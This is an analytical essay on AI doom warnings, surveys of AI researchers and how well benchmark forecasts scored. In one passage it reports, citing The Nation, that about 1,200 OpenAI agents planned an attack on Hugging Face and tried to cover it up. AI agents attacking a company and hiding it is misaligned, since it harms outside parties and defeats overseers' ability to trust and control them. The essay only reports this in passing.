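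Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* gives a longer historical case. After the First World War, writers all over the West expected new weapons to destroy civilisation. Later generations expected the same of nuclear war, overpopulation and global warming, but civilisation has survived. The essay concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning and should be judged separately. It also credits some interwar writers with foreseeing that air forces would bomb cities, although they overestimated the effects.

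How much this history should reassure us depends on how confident the warnings were. If ten unrelated disasters each have a 10% chance of happening, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35) that none of them will. Ten failed warnings in a row would therefore count heavily against someone who had been certain each time, but only mildly against someone who had said 10%. The historical record also could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

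Some advocates now make forecasts that others can check. In November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave roughly a 20% chance that, within a year, AI systems acting against their makers' intentions would stop people from going about life normally (quoted in Wennerberg 2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*). If life is normal in November 2027, that will count only slightly against Shlegeris, because he gave that outcome roughly an 80% chance. Judging his accuracy would require many such forecasts, preferably about smaller events that happen more often.

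In his essay from the summer of 2025, Marcus listed about a dozen weaknesses of language models and wrote that expecting solutions to all of them within 24 to 36 months "beggars belief". That period isn't over, and he may well be right, since only one of the weaknesses has to remain. He was also "hard-pressed to find any domain" in which the models truly acted on their own. A year later, as The Nation reports, some 1,200 of OpenAI's agents planned an attack on the company Hugging Face and then tried to cover it up. This doesn't prove him wrong about the models of 2025, which he was describing, but his description was a poor guide to the next twelve months.

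### Speeding up the race

In that essay, Marcus mainly argues that doomers undermined their own cause. He says they wanted to slow AI down, but by announcing that it would soon transform the world, they gave AI companies free publicity and persuaded governments that they had to have the technology. His example is a dispute earlier in 2026 between Amodei and the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Amodei refused to let the military use his company's AI for mass surveillance or for drones with no human in control. Hegseth turned to Altman, who signed a contract that Marcus calls weak and full of loopholes. Marcus suspects that Hegseth was so aggressive partly because doomers had oversold AI.

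He grants that they mostly had good intentions, so this charge is about consequences. The charge could be true even if every warning is correct. Speeding up AI would be a worse mistake if the doomers are right about the danger than if Marcus is right that the models are unreliable.

It is hard to know what would have happened without the warnings. A commenter on Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, in a forum for effective altruists, wrote that "the AI Safety community has created the AGI race" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). The commenter first sets aside "counterfactuals and uncertainties", but the claim is itself about a counterfactual. The same commenter says that ChatGPT attracted billions of dollars to AI research. Investors who had seen ChatGPT hardly needed a warning about extinction to become interested in AI.

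A stronger version of the charge is that safety-minded people sped up the race by building the models. According to Fast Company, OpenAI started as a nonprofit because its founders thought AI too risky to leave to the profit motive. Amodei, who said in 2017 that he feared an arms race, helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3 and then co-founded one of OpenAI's main rivals. If Gwern was right that OpenAI's rivals could have built a GPT-3 but hadn't, OpenAI brought large language models forward, though no one knows whether by one year or five.

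Advocates disagree about how to answer this. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz thinks that people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop and tell others to stop. Alexander calls this position "SURA", short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He supports a worldwide pause but doubts it will happen. By Mowshowitz's summary, he fears that humanity's chances get worse if careful people leave and the race goes on without them. Alexander's argument works only if the remaining companies would carry on at nearly the same speed. That assumption would also clear OpenAI's founders of most of the blame for starting the race.

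### Surveys and their funders

Alexander's evidence that independent experts are worried comes largely from a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers. More than half put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or higher. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led the survey. Critics attacked her earlier survey of 2,778 researchers in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Part of AI Impacts' money came from organisations that promote effective altruism, and some researchers suggested that this had influenced the questions.

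The funding raises a doubt about motive, but we can test how a question's wording affects the answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the earlier survey because he found many of its questions slanted. For some, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine better than people at every task. A researcher might see a 50% chance that such a machine will ever exist, and a 10% chance that it would then wipe us out. Her overall estimate would be 5%, but she would answer 10% to a question that assumes the machine exists. Both answers would be honest, but a headline writer could easily confuse them.

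Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the question about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper, objected that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that busy senior people ignore such invitations. Grace's group had invited about 20,000 researchers, and only about 14% answered. If half of those gave at least a 5% chance of disaster, the true share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 7% to 93%. Either extreme is unlikely, because the people who didn't answer would have to be almost unanimous, but we can't learn from the survey alone how much their views differed from those of the people who did.

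Grace replied that at least one survey should ask whether researchers consider extinction a real concern. She said she had written a well-known essay on the arguments against expecting it, and that her colleagues' views were more varied than people assumed. Her group had also contacted more researchers and added conferences in response to earlier criticism. These are reasonable answers to concerns about the authors' bias, but they don't address Dietterich's point about wording. A group with different funders could settle much of the argument by giving half of a new sample Grace's questions and the other half Dietterich's preferred ones.

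He also doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully before they answer, an objection that would apply even to a perfectly neutral survey. If he is right, such a survey would measure how researchers feel about the future, which is worth knowing but is weak evidence of how large the risk is.

### What sincerity proves

Wennerberg assumes that AI safety researchers mean what they say, and thinks their tone is why they have such trouble convincing others that they do. Hubinger reported the possible end of humanity casually, and then went on working at Anthropic. Wennerberg writes that he would be out of his mind with fear if he believed in such a risk. He contrasts the researchers with members of the protest group Stop AI, whose sincerity nobody doubts and whom police have arrested for chaining themselves to OpenAI's gates.

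Calm is weak evidence of insincerity, since surgeons and soldiers also learn to talk calmly about death. Even if everyone agreed that Hubinger was as frightened as the people at the gates, we would learn nothing new about AI. Kokotajlo's willingness to lose $2 million shows that he believes his estimate of a roughly 80% chance that AI kills everyone, but not that 80% is a better estimate than 8%.

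OpenAI's 2019 warning is a useful precedent because Jack Clark and his colleagues seem to have meant it, yet they expected most misuse of language models years too early. Sincerity counts for something when the speaker knows things outsiders don't. Insiders may have learned something from an unreleased model, so we should ask what they saw. Ball is right to complain that journalists showed little interest in where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from.

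### What the public thinks of the advocates

There seems to be no published survey on whether people trust AI safety advocates, or what they understand by the word "doomer". The nearest is another part of Rethink Priorities' 2025 survey of about 5,600 American adults, conducted between February and April and weighted to match the population. Rethink Priorities asked whether they had heard of various ideas, organisations and people, some connected with AI safety, and included invented names to find out how many people claim to know things that don't exist.

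| Name | Share who said they had heard of it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 62% |
| Sam Altman | 18% |
| effective altruism | 12% |
| "Globally Neutral Advocacy" (invented) | 8% |
| longtermism, the view that the far future matters greatly | 5% |
| Nick Bostrom, author of a 2014 book on the dangers of superintelligence | 1–2%, about the same as an invented person |

When the researchers asked people to explain effective altruism, only 1% to 2% of adults could do so even roughly. About two-thirds of them had a positive view of it and 20–28% a negative one, but this group was perhaps only a hundred people. Everyone else read a short description, which 57% liked and 7% didn't. It mentioned charities for global poverty and factory farming before AI, so we can't infer from their answers how those people would feel about Hubinger. The survey also predates Coxon's resignation and the attack on Hugging Face,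 which may have made some advocates much better known.

Several newer polls measure something close to this. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 24% of Americans have at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that 74% have little or none. Amodei both leads a company and warns about AI, so the results don't show whether people distrust executives or their warnings. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 69% of whom had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The poll didn't measure whether they believed the people giving that warning. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that Democrats and Republicans differ in how much they trust scientists in general to protect the public's interests.

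The remaining evidence is anecdotal. At a book talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, Wennerberg asked why campaigners against extinction and campaigners against data centres have so little to do with each other, and the audience laughed. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a march past Anthropic's office in March 2026 that drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. In April someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted in the online chat of PauseAI, a group that campaigns against AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack, while many strangers on social media cheered it. Their comments suggest anger at AI executives but aren't evidence of any opinion about PauseAI.

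## Expert surveys from before GPT-3, compared with what happened

Gwern asked people who doubted the scaling hypothesis whether they had made written predictions of abilities like GPT-3's. Several hundred machine-learning researchers had come close to doing so in 2016, when they estimated how soon AI could write a history essay, a short computer program or a bestselling novel. Their answers are better evidence than the blog posts and quotations people usually cite, because they include dates and probabilities, and nobody picked them out afterwards for being wrong.

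### The 2016 survey

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. They wrote to 1,634 people who had published papers at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. Most respondents worked in universities. On average, those who didn't reply had more citations and had spent longer in the field (11 years against 9), so the respondents were slightly more junior than the full group contacted.

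The questionnaire covered 32 milestones, and at least 24 randomly chosen respondents considered each one. Some were physical, such as folding laundry or having a two-legged robot win a 5-kilometre race. Several were games, and about a dozen involved language or code, including writing a high-school history essay that would get a high grade without being flagged by plagiarism software. Grace and colleagues asked when each task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

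Some respondents gave the number of years until AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do the task. Others gave the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. For the essay, the first group's median answers were 2, 7 and 15 years, so the median respondent gave AI an even chance of being able to write a good school essay by 2023.

### Levermore's score

A Brier score is the average squared gap between the probabilities someone gave and what happened, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 70% chance of managing one task and a 20% chance of managing another, and it manages only the first. The squared gaps are (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, so the score is 0.065. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

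Patrick Levermore (2023), of the research group Rethink Priorities, scored the 2016 answers in March 2023. He used only the respondents who had given years. He judged which tasks AI had publicly managed by February 2023 and compared this with the chances the researchers had given for 5.5 years after the survey, allowing one more year because of the definition of "feasible". He also rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability in the question, or up to 10% if it was lower. This makes the whole calculation short enough to show:

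| Rounded forecast | Tasks | Managed by AI | Squared gaps added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Levermore reports a score of 0.21, which is 6.80 divided by 32. He worried that rounding was unfair to the researchers, but it made little difference. The score is 0.22 if we draw straight lines between the dates they gave and read off the chance at 5.5 years.

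Levermore concluded that the researchers had done fairly well. By his estimate, they expected about 9 of the 32 tasks to be feasible by then, and he counted 10 that were. When he moved all their dates 1.5 times further away or closer, the score got worse, to about 0.27 and 0.29 respectively.

That conclusion seems a little generous. Someone who gave every task the same 30% chance would also have scored 0.21 or 0.22, though they would have needed to guess in advance that about a third of the tasks would be achieved, which isn't easy. The comparison suggests that the researchers did well mainly because they expected about the right number of successes. They were much worse at predicting which tasks would succeed.

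Levermore thought the researchers also had some skill at telling which tasks were easier, because the score rose to 0.31 when he shuffled their forecasts at random among the tasks. But he shuffled them only once, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. So the researchers did have some of this skill, but less than his one shuffle suggests.

Most of their error comes from the six tasks that AI managed even though the rounded forecast was only 10%. Five of these involve language or code: writing simple Python programs, transcribing speech, explaining moves in a computer game, and answering two kinds of open question. Those five account for 4.05 of the 6.80 points of error.

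### Disagreements over grading

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Alexander compared the same median dates with the years when AI first managed each task. He counted six forecasts that were too early and six that were too late, and called the overall result "just right". He also noted that AI had missed just one of the dates by which the researchers were 90% sure of success, the one for Angry Birds, though only three of those dates had passed.

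The forecast for the school essay impressed him most. The researchers had predicted 2023, and by his grading AI managed it that year. In February 2023, however, Levermore had marked the essay as not yet done. Results at the time were mixed. A British history teacher gave ChatGPT's essay on whaling and the industrial revolution 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high grade. Another teacher found two of its history essays below average. A philosophy professor in Michigan called a paper that a student had produced with ChatGPT the best in his class, but the student may have done much of the work. GPT-4 came out that March, and Levermore later said he thought it met the standard, though he hadn't looked closely.

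If we mark the essay as done, the researchers' score worsens from 0.21 to 0.24, because the rounded forecast for it was 10%. Alexander counts the same essay as their best success because he compares dates instead of probabilities.

Other tasks are also hard to score. In March 2020 DeepMind announced Agent57, a program that beat the human benchmark on Atari games. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, count this as reaching the Atari milestone, but Levermore and Alexander both mark the milestone as unreached. Alexander dates speech transcription to 2022 in one table and marks it as unreached in another. Levermore put the true number of successes between 7 and 15.

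The strictness of the grading can determine whether the surveyed researchers look too cautious or too bold. Zhang and colleagues accepted only two of the 2016 milestones, poker and Atari, as reached by the start of 2022, when the forecasts implied about four. By that count, the researchers had expected slightly too much. But Zhang and colleagues also thought that essays, factual questions and reading aloud might already be feasible, and they knew of nobody who had tested recent language models on them. The researchers had forecast when each ability would become feasible, and a grader who waits for a public demonstration will tend to date it later than that.

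### Language and coding milestones

The first date in the table below is the median from respondents who gave years, the figure Levermore and Alexander used. The second date is from Grace and colleagues, who combined both versions of the question. The years of success are from Alexander.

| Milestone | Forecast from people who gave years | Forecast from both versions | First managed | Error of the first forecast |
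|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2024 | 2021 | 5 years too late |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2026 | 2022 | 4 years too late |
| Answer questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2026 | 2022 | 4 years too late |
| Explain a program's moves in a game | 2026 | 2026 | 2022 | 4 years too late |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2026 | 2024 | 2022 (disputed) | 4 years too late |
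| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2026 | 2023 (disputed) | none |
| Answer simple factual questions | 2021 | 2023 | 2022 | 1 year too early |
| Handle phone banking | 2022 | 2024 | not by 2023 | too early |
| Translate as well as a bilingual amateur | 2023 | 2024 | not by 2023 | unknown |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 2026 | 2025 | not by 2023 | unknown |
| Learn to translate speech from subtitled films | 2026 | 2026 | not by 2023 | unknown |
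| Decode an unknown language from one bilingual text | 2036 | 2033 | not by 2023 | unknown |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 2046 | 2049 | not by 2023 | unknown |

For the seven tasks with a year of success, the forecasts were about three years too late on average, whichever column we use. In the second column all seven were too late, including the essay. The average probably exaggerates the error somewhat, because it includes only tasks AI had managed by 2023 and so leaves out those where the researchers were too optimistic. Both gradings are more than three years old, and today's models can probably do at least some of the tasks in the lower half of the table.

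Relative to their forecasts, language and coding tasks were achieved earlier than most other tasks. Alexander dates six tasks as achieved clearly before their forecasts. Five are in the table above, and the sixth was building a 3D model of a scene from a video. Five other tasks had not been achieved by the end of 2022, although their forecast dates had passed. Three were video games, one was folding laundry, and one was phone banking, the only language task of the five. Levermore also noticed that text and coding were ahead of forecast, while games and robots were behind.

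The researchers' median forecast was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks, including writing Python, answering open-ended questions, assembling any Lego set and winning the robot race. AI wrote the Python after five years, but robots still hadn't won the race after seven, a difference the researchers hadn't anticipated. Some of them may have picked ten years as a round number because they had no particular reason to pick another.

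Part of the gap may reflect where companies spent their money. Zhang and colleagues point out that university groups with little computing power had won most of the Angry Birds contests, and that perhaps no large company had tried. DeepMind's StarCraft program reached the top 0.15% of players on the European server but never beat the very best. If these games went unsolved for lack of effort, the forecasts of when AI could master them may have been more accurate than they look. Lack of effort can't explain the errors on the language tasks, where the researchers' dates were too late even though success required a working system.

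### Wording, and the people behind a median

The median prediction of seven years for the school essay came from only 20 people, although Alexander attributed the prediction to a panel of 352 experts. Their answers ranged from 1 year to 20, with a quarter saying four years or less and a quarter saying ten or more. With so few answers spread so widely, a handful of different respondents could easily have moved the median by a year or two.

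Another 22 respondents estimated the chance that the essay would be feasible within a fixed time. Their median was 25% for ten years and 50% for twenty, or by 2036. The two groups came from the same population and considered the same essay, yet their dates differ by 13 years. The forecast looks perfect if judged by the first group alone, but the second group was badly wrong.

Respondents generally give later dates when asked to estimate probabilities for fixed years. Levermore checked ten of the tasks and found later dates for five, the same dates for three and earlier dates for two. Nobody knows which way of asking gives better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues averaged the results from both.

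Rewording the question made an even larger difference. The combined forecast gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2138. It is hard to see how machines could do every task and still need another 77 years to do every job. One possible reason is that respondents asked about occupations first had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Alexander's explanation is that most respondents had never considered the question and made up an answer on the spot.

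Forecasts also differed between groups, which a median doesn't show. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected machines to do every task within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it to take 74. Forecasts didn't differ much by number of citations or seniority.

### The 2019 survey

Zhang and colleagues' survey is especially useful here because it took place between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Most of the answers came in September and October 2019, seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. Some respondents received corrected questions in March 2020, two months before the GPT-3 paper. The main sample was researchers who had published at the 2018 editions of the same two conferences, and 296 of them gave usable forecasts.

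Zhang and colleagues asked again about 18 of the 2016 milestones, but they asked when each would be "achieved and made public", so that others could check the result. That wording should make the dates later, because a laboratory has to choose to do the task and then announce it. But 13 of the 18 dates moved earlier. The date for writing a bestselling novel moved about 25 years earlier, and the date for matching the best students in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest, moved 29 years earlier. Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress in language models may explain the change for novels.

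The dates for everyday writing and coding didn't move earlier in the same way. People who gave years now saw a 50% chance that AI would write simple Python programs by 2029, three years later than the date given in 2016, although this is based on only 11 answers. AI was doing well on simple Python by 2021. They also gave 2029 for the history essay, but that question had become harder because it now asked for ten pages at college level.

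The respondents who estimated probabilities did better. They gave the college essay a 50% chance within five years (by 2024) and Python a 40% chance. So in 2019 the people who gave years were more pessimistic about the essay than those who gave probabilities, the reverse of 2016. Giving a task a 40% chance within five years isn't a serious mistake if it happens within two, but people who had recognised GPT-2 as the start of rapid progress would probably have given higher probabilities.

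Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, and could compare 49 people's answers on when machines would be able to do every task. The group's median forecast moved from 2062 to 2076. In such a small group the change could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that GPT-2 had convinced these researchers that AI was advancing faster than they had thought.

### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

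Grace's group asked about all 32 milestones again in the summer of 2022, two years after GPT-3. About 17% of the researchers they contacted replied, and most had not taken the survey before. The table compares some of the predicted dates from three surveys, using only answers from people who gave years.

| Milestone | Asked in 2016 | Asked in 2019 | Asked in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2029 | 2025 |
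| Write a good history essay | 2023 | 2029 (college level) | 2025 |
| Explain a program's moves in a game | 2026 | 2026 | 2031 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2026 | 2024 | 2027 |
| Translate as well as a bilingual amateur | 2023 | 2024 | 2027 |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 2046 | 2034 | 2032 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam | 2051 | 2032 | 2027 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2039 | 2037 |

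The 2022 forecasts were terrible by Alexander's grading. AI reached nine milestones earlier than the median forecast date and none later, and the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon. Some of the nine had already been reached before the survey. For example, a program had beaten top poker players in 2019, but respondents thought this would take until 2027.

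Respondents may have assumed that a question about a solved problem meant something harder, so the poker answer proves little. Alexander gives a better test using ChatGPT, which appeared about three months after the survey closed. His judges decided that it met five further milestones, which the respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. The respondents had been able to read about GPT-3 for two years when they answered, so a lack of published evidence can't explain the mistake.

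Alexander's explanation also casts doubt on the good result from 2016. He suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds suitable for a problem, such as three for an easy one and five to ten for a harder one, and give the same number whenever they are asked. The dates in the survey slipped by a median of three years between 2016 and 2022. They would have slipped by six if everyone had repeated the same number, and by none if everyone had kept to the same date, so this theory is about half right. Five to ten years happened to be a good answer for many language tasks in 2016, but it was badly out of date by 2022.

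After ChatGPT and GPT-4, the forecast dates began to move earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the 2022 forecasts with those from autumn 2023, when each task received about 250 estimates. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, the dates for 21 moved earlier and those for 11 moved later. The average shift was one year earlier, and since a year had passed between the surveys, the average wait shrank by about two years. The forecast date for machines doing every task better than people had moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but it jumped to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

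The wording of the question mattered as much as before. In 2023, respondents asked for years put that last event 17 years away, and those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. But even theיsecond group expected it sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years, so the change in opinion was real. Grace's group ran the survey again in 2024 and published the results in September 2026.

The largest forecasting error may turn out to be in mathematics. In 2023, the combined forecast was still that machines would take 22 years, until 2045, to prove theorems good enough for top journals. OpenAI's October 2026 results on open problems don't clearly meet this milestone, which requires a machine to come up with such theorems itself and prove them routinely, without help. But even if that takes five more years, the researchers who said 2066 in the first survey will have been 35 years too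 late.

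## Benchmark forecasts made after GPT-3, and how they scored

Levermore and Alexander could grade the same school essay differently because judging its quality is subjective. Benchmarks leave less room for disagreement, since each question has a right answer and the result is a percentage. In 2021, forecasters began predicting these percentages for future models, and we can now score several rounds of their predictions.

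### What MMLU and MATH ask

Many of these forecasts were about two benchmarks, MMLU and MATH. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on a wide range of subjects, which its makers collected from practice papers for American exams and similar sources. Here is an invented question of the same type:

> A stone falls from rest. Taking gravity as 10 m/s² and ignoring the air, how far does it fall in the first three seconds? (A) 15 m (B) 30 m (C) 45 m (D) 90 m

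MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, came out in September 2020. Guessing gives a score of about 25%, and a score of about 90% would mean expert-level knowledge in every subject. Most models at the time did little better than guessing, but GPT-3 scored 44%. Ajeya Cotra, a grantmaker in AI research, and the journalist Kelsey Piper reviewed these early results in 2023 for the blog Planned Obsolescence.

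MATH uses problems from contests for the best American high-school students, and the solver has to produce the answer instead of picking it from a list. A made-up example is "What are the last two digits of 7²⁰²²?" The last two digits of the powers of 7 cycle through 07, 49, 43 and 01, and 2022 is two more than a multiple of four, so the answer is 49. Computer science students scored between 40% and 90%, while the best model in January 2021 scored about 7%.

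"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reported that accuracy rose very slowly with model size. It concluded that if this continued, substantial progress would need better algorithms "rather than just scale".

### Steinhardt's contest of 2021

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley whose group had created the MATH benchmark, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score any model would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Cotra calls them superforecasters, meaning people with a measured record of accurate forecasts.

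| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast for June 2022 | Best score in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | contest mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | exam knowledge | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | recognising images that someone has altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The two forecasts for video and image benchmarks were close. The results on MMLU and MATH fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. They had thought a MATH score above 20% was extremely unlikely.

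The MATH result depended partly on timing. It came from Minerva, a Google model with extra training on mathematical text, which Google published on the day the forecasts fell due. If Google had published it a day later, the record for June 2022 would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. That would hardly have changed the verdict on their overall view, because they had predicted only 21% for June 2023 and 52% for June 2025, and Minerva almost reached the 2025 figure three years early.

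Low pay could explain careless forecasts, since the average participant stood to earn about $20 per question. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the MATH score for 2026. Minerva's 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of their forecast, so they had given only about a one-in-four chance of a higher score four years later.

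Steinhardt had expected even less progress than the paid forecasters did. In 2021 he wrote that the prediction of over 50% by 2025 surprised him, and he believed that most of his colleagues expected slower progress than he did. That belief is the main evidence that researchers did worse than the forecasters, because hardly any researchers had recorded a numerical forecast.

### The 2023 round

In July 2022, a few weeks after Minerva, Steinhardt published his own probabilities for the best MATH and MMLU scores as of June 2023. The actual scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the MATH result was at his 41st percentile, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score, and the MMLU result was at his 66th. He judged the combined forecast of users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, slightly better than his.

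Hypermind's forecasters did reasonably well on MATH this time but again missed badly on MMLU, although they had a month longer and could have read his post. In it he had pointed out that their median forecast for MMLU a year ahead was 72.5%, while combining two already published methods should give about 74.2%.

Because Steinhardt had also written down his reasons, he could check whether he had been right by accident. He had named most of the improvements that raised the MATH score, but had forgotten that larger models would also train on more text.

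Steinhardt concluded that experts had forecast better than generalists, the reverse of his impression a year earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, repeats that machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year. As Steinhardt noted, the comparison is uneven. His 2021 impression of experts came from hallway conversations, while the later forecasts were formal and carried a small reward. Researchers may have learned from Minerva, or they may think harder when someone asks for a probability. The results can't separate these explanations, because they cover only two benchmarks and were scored by one of the forecasters.

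A commenter on Steinhardt's post had declined to forecast MMLU in another contest because he knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Outsiders' apparent poor judgement may have been partly a lack of information that AI companies already had.

### The tournament of 2022

The other contest was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process with incentives both for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate. Participants made their last changes by 31 October, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

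The superforecasters' first forecast for MATH was poor. It gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% in 2024, when Minerva had scored only slightly less than that in 2022. They had failed to foresee Minerva, and some may have run out of time to take it into account. They raised their forecasts in the later stages, but the experts still expected higher scores, with a median forecast of 80% for 2024.

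By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. It published the full results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, and summarised them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

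| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| the score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| the score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| the score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The olympiad is a contest for the world's best school mathematicians. The superforecasters gave a gold-medal score by 2025 a 2.3% chance, or about 1 in 43. Unlikely events do sometimes happen, and the four outcomes aren't independent, since a better language model raises several scores at once. One big surprise could therefore produce all four errors, but it would still be a surprise about language models, the technology in dispute.

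The same people expected too much progress in climate technology, so general caution doesn't explain their errors on AI. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, and the experts forecast 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts, so their weakness was fairly specific to AI.

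The institute also compared everyone's forecasts with two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. On average, individual forecasters beat neither. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which "no change" is a good guess. It would have been a terrible guess for MATH, and someone who learned from the other questions to expect little change would have been misled about AI.

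Participants' accuracy on these questions barely correlated with how likely they thought human extinction or other catastrophes were by 2100. The tournament is good evidence that both groups underestimated language models, but their poor scores don't show that the more worried participants were right about the dangers.

### Who was surprised

In 2023 Cotra concluded in Planned Obsolescence that language models had surprised machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and most other people. She thought researchers had become better at predicting benchmarks by late 2022, while superforecasters' predictions were still too low. The results of the 2023 round surprised Metaculus users and Steinhardt least.

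Cotra's evidence is much stronger for the forecasters than for the researchers. Apart from Steinhardt in 2021, she found no researchers who had predicted MATH or MMLU scores in advance. For the rest of the field, she relied on surveys about milestones and on what people said afterwards. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told a US Senate committee that ChatGPT had surprised him and many others. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said he had once thought anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away. Researchers also told Cotra privately that GPT-4's programming and reasoning surprised them even after they had used ChatGPT.

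People who say they were surprised are probably telling the truth, since that's slightly embarrassing for an expert to admit. But those who had expected the progress had less reason to call a grantmaker about it, and we can't judge how large either group was from statements made afterwards.

Cotra also expected spending to surprise forecasters. Both groups in the 2022 tournament had predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost about $100–180 million. She thought a run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. Her figure is hard to check because companies seldom publish the cost of a single run, but she reasoned sensibly that a forecast that extrapolates from past gains in performance will be too low if developers start spending much faster.

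### Forecasts for 2025

By the end of 2024, forecasters could learn from several earlier surprises. Epoch AI reviewed a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, in which 421 people predicted scores for the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Many held views common among AI safety advocates. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The results therefore show how well people with those views predict ordinary progress.

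| Benchmark | What it tests | Score when people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | machine-learning problems (1 = human experts' baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing faults in real Python software | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
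| FrontierMath | very hard mathematics | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The later figures in the third column come from o3, an OpenAI model, and the organisers added them several weeks after the survey opened. Anyone who answered after that already knew about more than half of FrontierMath's eventual rise. Still, the median forecast was far better than the forecasts of 2021. It was nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Epoch AI originally called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, based on a result of 66.3%, but against the corrected result it was more than 12 points too low.

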